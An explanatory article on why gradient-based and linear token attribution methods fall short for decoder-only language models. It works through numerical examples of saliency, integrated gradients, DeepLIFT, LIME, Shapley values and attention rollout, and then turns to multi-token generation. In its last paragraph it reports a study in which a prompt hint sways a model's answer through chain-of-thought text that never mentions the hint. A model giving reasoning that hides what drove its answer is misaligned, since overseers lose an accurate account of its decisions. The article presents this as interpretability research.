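# Why gradient-based and linear token attribution methods fail for decoder-only language models

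## What does a token attribution claim about a language model?

Token attribution is a family of methods for explaining a language model's output. Each method gives every token of the input (a word or a piece of a word) a number for how much it contributed to that output. Developers use these numbers to trace a false statement in a summary, find citations for a generated answer, or look for the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful reply. Most of the common methods either take derivatives of the output with respect to the input or fit a linear model to the output. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these methods on models that generate text.

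### From text to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes their computation step by step. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary contains common words, frequent word segments such as "ing" and "pre", and single characters, so any text can be written as tokens. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of numbers learned in training. Many models add a second vector for the token's position, because without it word order would make no difference.

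Attention moves information between positions. For the position it is updating, the model computes a query vector q, and for every position t in the context it computes a key vector kₜ and a value vector vₜ. Position t receives the weight

αₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ / √d),

where d is the length of the key vectors. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A transformer runs several of these attention heads side by side in every layer and follows them with a small feedforward network that contains a nonlinear function. The exponentials, the products of weights and values (both of which depend on the input) and the feedforward networks together make the model's output a nonlinear function of the embeddings.

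After the last layer, a decoder-only model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σᵥ exp(z_v). Researchers often work with the logarithm of this probability, because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 correspond to log-probabilities of about −0.1 and −4.6.

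In an encoder model such as BERT, every position can attend to every other. A decoder-only model such as GPT or Llama applies a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so later tokens get zero weight. Phuong and Hutter call this masking the main architectural difference between BERT and GPT. People also use the two kinds of model differently. An encoder with a classifier on top runs once and returns a distribution over a few labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". A decoder-only model returns a distribution over the whole vocabulary, adds one token from it to the input, and runs again, a process called autoregressive generation.

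Each step of that process is still a classification, with the vocabulary as the set of labels. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore treats any attribution method for classifiers as usable on a single step.

### One score per token

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a token attribution method as a function that takes the model, the input sequence X, a set of parts of X to score, and the generated sequence Y, and returns one real number per part. The parts may be sentences or paragraphs, but here they are single tokens. Computing the scores also requires choosing a target, which is the quantity to be explained, such as the log-probability of one generated token.

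In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) assembled a test set from stories and science questions. One input opens with a sentence about a protagonist who comes home to her village after a winter storm and thinks about her dead father. The next sentence is "Photosynthesis primarily occurs in the leaves of the plant, where chloroplasts capture light." A question follows: in which part of the plant does photosynthesis mainly happen? The model answers "leaves". An attribution method should return a number for every token in the input, including "storm", "chloroplasts" and the word "leaves" in the passage.

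*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) explains why attention weights make poor token attributions, even though they supply one number per token. A weight records how much one head draws on one position at one point in the computation. By then, the vector at that position may already contain information from other tokens, so a large weight on the position of "light" could reflect content from "leaves". Methods that follow the whole computation from embeddings to output avoid this particular confusion.

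### What the number can mean

If the word "leaves" in the passage gets a score of 2, that number could be any of three quantities, and it is often unclear from published heat maps which one it is.

**Local sensitivity** is the rate at which the target changes when the token's embedding changes by a tiny amount. The gradient measures it, and the length of the gradient vector gives one number per token.

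**The effect of removal** is the difference between the target with the token and the target without it. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe measuring it by running the model twice and subtracting. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence this way, so a token influences an answer if removing it makes the answer substantially less likely. "Removal" must also be defined, since it can mean deleting the word, replacing it with a mask token or setting its embedding to zero. Deleting "leaves" from the passage produces "occurs in the of the plant", and some of the fall in probability may come from the broken sentence rather than the lost information.

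**A share of the output** is the part of a fixed total that a method assigns to one token. The total is the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on a baseline that the method chooses, such as an input in which every embedding is zero. The shares must add up to this total, a property called completeness.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example of two investments to show that sensitivity and contribution can rank inputs differently, even in a linear model. The final capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to the final capital if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second, so the second has the higher sensitivity. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and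 $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a paper on neural networks in geoscience, notes that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output. Its example is sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) with both inputs at zero, where the output is 1. The slope in x₁ is 1 although the sine term adds nothing to the output, and the slope in x₂ is 0 although the cosine term supplies all of it.

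Removal and shares do agree on a linear model if they use the same baseline, and the literature often puts them under one name. (Ancona and colleagues call both "global" attribution; Bastings and Filippova call both "saliency".) On a nonlinear model they separate. An invented miniature of the photosynthesis example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, is enough to see it. Let a run from 0 to 1 as the passage word "leaves" fades in from a blank, let b do the same for "photosynthesis" in the question, and hold everything else fixed. Suppose the answer "leaves" has a log-probability of −4.1 when both words are blank (a probability of about 2%), and that the two words raise it by

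f(a, b) = min(3a + 2b, 4).

With both words present, the sum is 5, but the cap limits the gain to 4, so the answer has a log-probability of −0.1, or a probability of about 90%. If we fade either word very slightly, the sum stays above the cap, so both sensitivities are zero. Blanking "leaves" completely lowers the gain from 4 to 2 and the probability to 12%. Blanking "photosynthesis" instead lowers the gain to 3 and the probability to 33%.

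The two removal effects add up to 3, but a method that gives shares must make them add up to 4. Integrated gradients, a widely used method of this kind, increases both words together from absent to fully present and adds up the slopes along the way. The slopes are 3 and 2 until the words are 80% present and zero after that, so the shares are 2.4 and 1.6. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each word's effect over the two orders in which the words can be added, which gives 2.5 and 1.5.

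| Score | "leaves" in the passage | "photosynthesis" in the question | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removal | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Share, integrated gradients | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Share, Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

All of these rows are correct, but they measure different properties of the same function. The two bottom rows differ because completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. A zero in the top row is a mistake only if someone reads it as "this word did not matter". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, objects to plain gradients because they can give a score of zero to an input that did matter. If a function rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat, the gradient at the flat end is zero even for the input that caused the rise.

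### Faithful scores and convincing scores

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. For token scores, the working definition of faithfulness is how well the scores predict what the model does when its input changes.

For the photosynthesis question, almost any reader would mark "leaves" in the second sentence as the evidence, so a heat map that highlights that word is plausible. Whether it is faithful depends on what the model used to produce its answer. The fact very likely appears many times in a large model's training data, so the model may answer "leaves" from the question alone. If so, the faithful map puts most of its weight on the question and little on the passage, and a human judge would rate it poorly. Jacovi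 and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of explanations or human-made answer keys, since both measure plausibility.

An attribution can also be useful to people without describing the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting the model's mistakes, because the plausible-looking maps accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model computed its answers.

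Nobody can observe a model's "true reasoning", so tests of faithfulness use proxies. Two that the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) lists as widely adopted are comprehensiveness (how much the output changes when the top-ranked tokens are removed) and sufficiency (how well the output is preserved when only those tokens are kept). Because both tests remove tokens, they favour scores that estimate the effect of removal, and a gradient can fail them even when it is exactly right about local sensitivity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would also stop classifying methods as simply faithful or unfaithful. A set of scores compresses the model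 and must lose some information, so a counterexample always exists, and it makes more sense to ask how faithful a method is, on which models and which inputs.

### The charge against encoder-era methods

Early work on attribution for neural networks focused on images. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey patch across photographs and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed. In the same year, Simonyan and colleagues mapped the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Li and colleagues applied gradients to text in 2016, and the dispute over attention weights that began in 2019 mostly concerned small recurrent text classifiers. After BERT appeared in October 2018, surveys of interpretability for text concentrated on encoder models of its type. Ferrando and colleagues describe how the success of decoder-only models then drew researchers to generation. *The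 Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists the main tools that followed for generated text: Inseq and an interface for the Captum library in 2023, ReAGent and ContextCite in 2024, and CAGE in 2025.

Pramanik and colleagues draw on this history to motivate their own method, HETA. They argue that most attribution techniques were made for encoders and rely on linear approximations, and therefore fail on decoder-only models that generate text. This argument contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

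1. *The methods come from encoder models.* This is loosely true. They come from classifiers, and several of the best known, integrated gradients among them, are older than BERT. Where a method comes from also proves nothing about how well it works elsewhere.

2. *The methods are linear and the models are not.* Ancona and colleagues prove a version of this. None of the methods they analyse can assign scores that add up to the true removal effect for every subset of the input, unless the model behaves linearly on the task. The proof makes no mention of generation, and the limit applies to a BERT classifier or an image network just as much. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise list the independence of contributions as an assumption behind heat maps in general.

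3. *Generation adds difficulties of its own.* An encoder's single label calls for one map, whereas a generated answer calls for a map at every token, and each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. These difficulties do belong to autoregressive models, but they concern what is under explanation. A method with no linear approximation in it would meet them too.

4. *The resulting scores are bad, and linearity is the reason.* Only experiments can settle this. A nonlinear function can be close to linear over the changes that matter, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that linear models fitted to the effects of ablation often predict those effects well. If scores turn out to be poor on generated text, the cause could be curvature, but it could also be a badly chosen target, an unsuitable baseline, or a test that measures plausibility.

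## How do gradient methods and linear surrogates compute their scores?

Two words are enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose a restaurant review contains the phrase "very good", and the target is the log-probability that a model's next token is "recommend". Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but here a single number stands for each word: a for "very" and b for "good". In this review a = 1 and b = 2, and a value of zero means that the word is absent. Measured from its value with both words absent, the target is

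f(a, b) = b + a²b.

In this invented function, "good" alone raises the target by 2, "very" alone doesn't change it, and the two together raise it by 4. Real intensifiers work roughly like this.

### Saliency

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear image classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so the paper approximates the network's class score near a given image with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the function with its tangent, and uses the tangent's slopes as the weights. A pixel's saliency is the size of its slope. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the slopes together, so a saliency map takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of pixels.

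The same calculation works for a language model, with embeddings in place of pixels. The slope for "very" is ∂f/∂a = 2ab = 4, and the slope for "good" is ∂f/∂b = 1 + a² = 2. Saliency therefore ranks "very" first, although "very" has no effect on the target without "good". The ranking is correct for tiny changes, because the target changes twice as fast with a as with b.

### From thousands of dimensions to one number

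In a real model, the slope for one token is a vector with as many components as the embedding, and it has to be reduced to a single score. For colour images, where each pixel has three channels, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. Text has no settled convention. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists work that uses the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the L2 norm (the length of the vector), the mean, and the dot product with the embedding. *GlobEnc* (2022) multiplies the gradient and embedding component by component, then takes the L2 norm of the result. For a token with gradient (3, −4) and embedding (2, 1), these five methods give scores of 7, 5, −0.5, 2 and about 7.2, respectively.

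| Reduction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the gradient | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | √(9 + 16) | 5 |
| Mean of the gradient | (3 − 4) / 2 | −0.5 |
| Dot product with the embedding | 3·2 − 4·1 | 2 |
| L2 norm of the componentwise product | √(36 + 16) | 7.2 |

Norms are never negative, so a word that makes the answer less likely can get the same high score as one that makes it more likely. The mean and the dot product keep a sign, but positive and negative components can cancel. If the gradient is (3, −4) and the embedding is (4, 3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, even though the gradient has length 5. Shrinking the embedding slightly would then barely change the target, but moving it in another direction, such as towards a different word, could still change it a great deal.

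Another weakness of the L1 norm and the mean is that both scores generally change when we rotate the embedding space, even if we adjust the model's first layer so that the model's outputs stay the same. The L2 norm and the dot product do not change.

### Input times gradient

The dot product in the table is a method of its own, usually called input times gradient. Its score for token i is eᵢ · ∇ᵢf(x), where eᵢ is the token's embedding and ∇ᵢf(x) is the part of the gradient that belongs to it. The reason for multiplying by the embedding comes from the Taylor expansion. Let x₋ᵢ be the input with eᵢ set to zero. If f is smooth, then

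f(x₋ᵢ) = f(x) − eᵢ · ∇ᵢf(x) + ½ eᵢᵀ Hᵢᵢ eᵢ,

where Hᵢᵢ is the token's own block of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at some point between x₋ᵢ and x. Rearranging gives the effect of removal:

f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ) = eᵢ · ∇ᵢf(x) − ½ eᵢᵀ Hᵢᵢ eᵢ.

Input times gradient keeps the first term on the right and drops the second, the curvature term. It therefore uses the tangent at the token's current embedding to estimate the effect of setting that embedding to zero. For "good" the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, which is exactly the removal effect, because f is linear in b. For "very" the estimate is 1 × 4 = 4, but the removal effect is only 2, since the target falls from 4 to 2. The dropped term, ½ × 4 × 1² = 2, accounts for the whole difference.

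The two scores sum to 8, twice the total change in the target. When all embeddings go to zero together, the dropped term also contains the Hessian blocks that couple different tokens. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the approximation as f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · x, which also omits the output at zero embeddings.

The method needs one forward and one backward pass, like saliency. Partly for this reason, *ABLE* (2026) uses it to compare language models by their attribution patterns, applying it to the total log-probability of each answer option.

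### Integrated gradients

For integrated gradients, which adds up slopes between a baseline x′ and the input x, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines the score of dimension i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and the integral is the average slope along this straight path. The value of "very" on the path is α, and the value of "good" is 2α. The slope for "very" is 4α², which averages 4/3, so its score is 1 × 4/3 ≈ 1.33. The slope for "good" is 1 + α², which also averages 4/3, so its score is 2 × 4/3 ≈ 2.67.

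These scores sum to 4, the full change in the target. To see why the scores always sum to the full change, note that by the chain rule the target changes along the path at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating each term separately gives the individual scores. The proof requires f to be continuous with well-behaved derivatives almost everywhere, but f doesn't have to be linear anywhere, and in the example it is cubic. Completeness also holds for tokens if each token's score is the sum of the scores over its dimensions, but not if it is their norm.

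In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over m points on the path, running a forward and a backward pass for each. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and recommends checking this. Its translation experiment required 100 to 1,000 points because the network was highly nonlinear. In the "very good" example, 4 evenly spaced points ending at the real input give a total of 4.81, and 20 points give 4.15.

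Other paths from baseline to input also satisfy completeness, but they divide the total differently among the inputs. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same values and the same role in the function. For text, the paper uses a baseline of zero embeddings, which has its own problems.

### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT, which computes scores without dozens of passes through the network. It runs the network once on the real input and once on a reference input, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two runs. A single backward pass then distributes the difference in the output over the inputs, so that their scores add up to that difference.

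That backward pass works like ordinary backpropagation except at the nonlinear units. Backpropagation uses the unit's tangent slope at the real input, while DeepLIFT's basic rule, Rescale, uses Δy/Δx, the slope of the straight line between the reference point and the real point. In the earlier function min(3a + 2b, 4), with both words absent in the reference, the sum inside the cap rises from 0 to 5 and the output rises from 0 to 4. The tangent slope at 5 is zero, but the Rescale slope is 0.8, which gives scores of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, the same as integrated gradients.

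The agreement isn't general. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule approaches integrated gradients when the steps away from the reference are small. For larger steps, DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a network is built. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives two networks that compute the same function, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero:

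ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

Two networks that compute the same function output 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. With zero as the reference for both inputs, DeepLIFT assigns x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, and 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because it uses only derivatives of the overall function.

The Rescale rule covers nonlinear units with one input, but the softmax in a transformer's attention has many inputs, and attention also multiplies weights by values, both of which vary. Software that applies DeepLIFT to a language model has to add its own rules for these steps. The "very good" function also multiplies two varying quantities, so the Rescale rule alone doesn't determine a score for it.

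### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a route that requires no access to the inside of the model. LIME deletes random sets of words from the text, runs the model on each reduced text, and fits a linear surrogate to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent. The fitted coefficient φᵢ is the word's score. In the regression, a reduced text counts for more if it is close to the original. Its weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two texts and σ is a width that the user sets. LIME also limits the explanation to K words, which it selects before the final fit.

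A linear surrogate requires one forward pass per sample, whatever the length of the text. With 5,000 samples, the example Ribeiro and colleagues give, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Their version for text treats the input as a bag of words, so every occurrence of a word shares one score. In the photosynthesis example, "photosynthesis" would have the same score in the passage and in the question. Attribution for language models usually gives each position its own zᵢ instead.

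The width σ can change the coefficients substantially. For "very good", the targets are 4 for both words, 0 for "very" alone, 2 for "good" alone and 0 for neither. If σ is very small, the version with neither word has almost no weight, and the coefficients approach 2 for "very" and 4 for "good", which is how much the model's value drops when each word is removed. With equal weights on all four versions and no limit on the number of words, the coefficients are 1 and 3, and the surrogate predicts 3.5 for the full phrase instead of the model's value of 4.

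### KernelSHAP and the Shapley value

Mismatches like this one led Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, to ask which weights the regression ought to use. They call a method additive if its explanation has the form g(z) above, and they show that LIME, DeepLIFT and four other methods all fit this description. They then require three properties. The scores plus φ₀ must equal the model's output on the full input. A feature that is absent from the input must score zero. And if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever else is present, the feature's score must not fall. Only one set of scores satisfies all three, the Shapley values:

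φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where v(S) is the target when only the tokens in S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out token i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

KernelSHAP gets these values from LIME's regression. It removes the limit on the number of words and gives a set of s tokens out of n the weight

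π(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the full set, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both ends. For "very good" the two scores must therefore sum to 4. The remaining data are the two single-word versions, with equal weights and targets of 0 and 2. The regression has to minimise (0 − φ_very)² + (2 − φ_good)² under that constraint, and the solution is 1 for "very" and 3 for "good". Averaging over orderings leads to the same result: "very" adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, and "good" adds 2 or 4.

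An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n tokens. A 50-token text has about 10¹⁵ subsets, so KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample and returns an estimate. Sampling can still take a lot of computation. *AtMan* (2023) estimates that LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand forward passes and calls them impractical for large language models. Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens requires considerably fewer passes.

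### Five answers for two words

| Method | "very" | "good" | Sum | Model passes for one target, n tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Input times gradient | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Leave-one-out removal | 2 | 4 | 6 | n + 1 forward |
| Integrated gradients, m points | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 | m forward, m backward |
| Shapley value | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2ⁿ forward if exact |

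Saliency ranks "very" first, input times gradient scores the two words equally, and removal, the Shapley value and integrated gradients rank "good" first. Saliency scores are slopes in different directions, so their sum has no meaning. The removal effects sum to 6 because they count the joint term, a²b = 2, twice, since removing either word eliminates it. The Shapley value splits this term equally between the words. Integrated gradients gives two thirds of it to "very" because a is squared in the product.

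As in the earlier table, all of these rows are calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences in results to choices that users rarely see. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* discusses one function on which integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree, and says that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

### Two senses of "linear"

Pramanik and colleagues list several methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, and write that most of them "assume local model linearity", a phrase that covers two different properties.

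If a function is linear *in the embeddings* near an input, its tangent there predicts the output after a small change. Input times gradient assumes that this linearity holds all the way from the real embedding to zero. Saliency relies on it only if a reader uses the gradient to predict the effect of a large change. DeepLIFT makes a related assumption inside the network, where it replaces each nonlinear unit with a straight line between two points.

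An explanation can also be additive *in which tokens are present*, meaning that it gives each token one number and has no terms for pairs or larger groups. LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients all produce such explanations. LIME uses additivity as a working assumption about how the model behaves near the text. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even there, and they suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the model's outputs on the samples.

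For integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, additivity describes the scores and doesn't restrict the model. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness for any function with suitable derivatives. The Shapley value exists for any function v, and KernelSHAP computes it by regression. If the regression includes all subsets, the result is exact even if the linear fit is poor. Lundberg and Lee do assume linearity in one optional step. They define v(S) as the model's average output given the tokens in S. To save computation, they allow a single run with average values in place of the missing features, which they justify by assuming independent features and a linear model. If the user defines absence as a fixed baseline from the start, the linearity assumption isn't needed.

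So input times gradient assumes local linearity, and LIME and DeepLIFT partly assume it. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP with a fixed baseline do not, but they lose information when they summarize each token's effect as a single number. For example, integrated gradients gives "very" a score of 1.33, but a text with "very" alone has a target of 0. No single score for "very" could be right both with and without "good".

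### The baselines in current studies

Recent work on language models still compares new methods with these old ones. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, run saliency, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on Llama and Mistral models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the L1 norm of the gradient, summed over each source's tokens, and a linear surrogate fitted separately to each example. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer a model's behaviour, tries plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, a variant of saliency that averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. *GBC* (2026), which studies systems of cooperating language models, tests both the gradient's L1 norm and its product with the input. Pramanik and colleagues include integrated gradients and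 ContextCite, a linear surrogate over sentences, in their main comparison, but not LIME or KernelSHAP, which they criticise in their introduction.

Their comparison also includes attention rollout, which uses neither gradients nor a fitted surrogate. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix W. They then form A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where the identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. Multiplying these matrices from the first layer to the last sums the weights of every route from an input token to a position in the last layer. The calculation needs only one forward pass, but it leaves out the value vectors and the feedforward networks. It also has no target, so the scores at a given position are the same for "recommend" as for any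 other possible next token. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's internal vectors change. Abnar and Zuidema tested the method only on encoders without a causal mask. They warn that rollout will favour the start of the text in a decoder, where more positions can attend to early tokens and these tokens collect more attention, unless the user first corrects for how many tokens each position can attend to.

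## What changes when the model writes its answer one token at a time?

The methods described so far explain one prediction at a time, such as "recommend" after "very good". A full answer takes many predictions, and the later ones depend on text the model has just written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, by Walker and Ewetz, gives an example from MorehopQA, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer. A passage mentions that Martha Coolidge directed *The Prince and Me*, a 2004 film in which Kam Heskin played Paige Morgan. The question identifies the film by Heskin's role and asks how many letters are between the first and last letters of the director's first name. The correct answer is 4, for "arth".

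Suppose a model is given a passage and replies, "The director is Martha Coolidge. The answer is 4." It has to get the name from the passage when it writes "Martha", but by the time it writes "4", the name is already in its reply.

### One row per generated token

A reply of n tokens consists of n predictions, so a complete explanation needs n attributions. They form a table with a row for every generated token and a column for every token in the prompt and the reply. Each row has scores only for the prompt and the tokens generated before that row's token, because no token can influence itself or an earlier one. The part of the table that relates generated tokens to each other is therefore lower-triangular, with zeros on the diagonal.

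Users usually want one score per prompt token for the whole reply or for a phrase in it. Most methods get this by keeping only the prompt columns and adding up the rows of interest, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution. Pramanik and colleagues extend HETA to longer targets by adding its scores over the target positions, which requires computation roughly proportional to the number of positions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead average attention weights over the generated tokens. A sum and an average rank the prompt tokens identically within one reply, but they can disagree between replies of different lengths because a sum tends to grow with length.

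Other ways of combining the rows can change the ranking within a single reply. In a hypothetical three-token reply, prompt token A scores 3, 0 and 0 for the generated tokens, and prompt token B scores 1, 1.5 and 1.5.

| How the rows are combined | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 4 |
| Largest score | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sum after scaling each row to a total of 1 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

B is slightly ahead on the plain sum, A is ahead on the largest score, and B is far ahead after scaling. The total also depends on whether the scores keep their signs. If a prompt token raises the log-probability of one generated token by 2 and lowers that of another by 2, its signed scores add up to 0, but their absolute values add up to 4. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* applies integrated gradients to reasoning text and separately measures the size of each segment's attributions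 and the consistency of their direction.

### What the gradient of an answer includes

Adding rows has a clear justification if the target is a log-probability and the method is linear in the target. The log-probability of a reply Y to a prompt X is a sum over steps:

log p(Y | X) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | X, y₍<t₎),

where y₍<t₎ stands for the reply tokens before position t. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

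∇ log p(Y | X) = Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | X, y₍<t₎).

For input times gradient, the sum of the rows is therefore exactly the attribution of the whole reply's log-probability. The same is true of integrated gradients if every row uses the same path from baseline to input. Saliency scores that use a norm don't add up this way. If a token's gradients at two steps are (3, −4) and (−3, 4), the gradient of the total log-probability is zero, but the two Euclidean norms add up to 10.

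Every term in the sum treats the earlier reply tokens as given. In practice, a program puts the finished reply after the prompt, runs the model once and reads off the probability of each reply token. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *DeltaTrace* that although the reply tokens are fixed, the model's internal vectors at those positions can still change with the prompt. For example, the position that holds "Martha" attends to the passage, and the position that predicts "4" can attend to "Martha". The gradient includes this route from the passage to "4", but it leaves out the possibility that a different prompt would have led the model to write a different name.

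The decoding program makes a discrete choice of one token, and the next step starts from that token's embedding. Suppose "Martha" has a probability of 0.95 and a tiny change to the prompt lowers it to 0.949. A program that always picks the most probable token still picks "Martha", so the same embedding enters the next step. The derivative of that embedding with respect to the prompt is zero. At the point where another name overtakes "Martha", the embedding jumps and has no derivative.

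Removing parts of the prompt doesn't solve this problem by itself. If leave-one-out removal, LIME and KernelSHAP rescore the original reply after each removal, they hold its text fixed, so they also leave out the prompt's effect on which tokens the model generates.

A derivative that includes the choice does exist, but it belongs to a different target. Let s(X) be the probability that the final answer is right when the model writes everything itself, and let m stand for a possible intermediate text. Then

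s(X) = Σₘ p(m | X) p(right | X, m),

and by the product rule

∇s = Σₘ p(m | X) ∇p(right | X, m) + Σₘ p(right | X, m) ∇p(m | X).

The first sum averages the fixed-text gradients over all the texts that the model might write. The second measures how the prompt changes the chance of each text. An ordinary gradient for the final answer gives the fixed-text gradient only for the text that the model wrote, and it leaves out the second sum entirely. A long reply has too many possible values of m to list, but sampling many replies gives an estimate.

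### Direct and total influence

An example with invented probabilities shows how much the second sum can matter. The model gets the director's name right with probability 0.95 when the passage about Coolidge is in the prompt, and 0.05 when it isn't. The final answer is right with probability 0.9 if the name is right, and 0.1 if the name is wrong. The passage affects the final answer only through the name.

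Suppose that the model wrote "Martha", and we delete the passage but leave the name in the reply. The final answer is still right with probability 0.9. If we let the model write the whole reply again, the probability with the passage is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86,

and without the passage it is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14.

| Probability of a right final answer | With the passage | Without it | Difference |
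|---|---|---|---|
| Reply fixed up to "Martha" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Whole reply written again | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

The difference in the first row is the passage's direct influence on the final answer, and the difference in the second row is its total influence. Causal mediation analysis divides the total effect into a natural direct effect, which bypasses a chosen intermediate variable, and a natural indirect effect, which passes through it (*Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, 2025). Here the intermediate variable is the name, the direct effect is 0, and the indirect effect is 0.72.

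Scoring the whole reply instead of the final answer recovers some of the passage's influence. Deleting the passage lowers the joint probability of the original name and answer from 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 to 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, a fall of about 2.9 in log-probability. But the entire fall comes from the row for "Martha", so a developer who selects "4" to see where it came from still gets a score of zero for the passage. The whole-reply score also includes influence on wording, so an instruction to address the user formally could change the reply's log-probability just as much without affecting the answer "4".

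Indirect effects also occur in real models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It added a hint towards one answer option to the prompt and separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning text. The paper reports indirect effects with 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. An attribution that held the reasoning fixed would miss this indirect effect.

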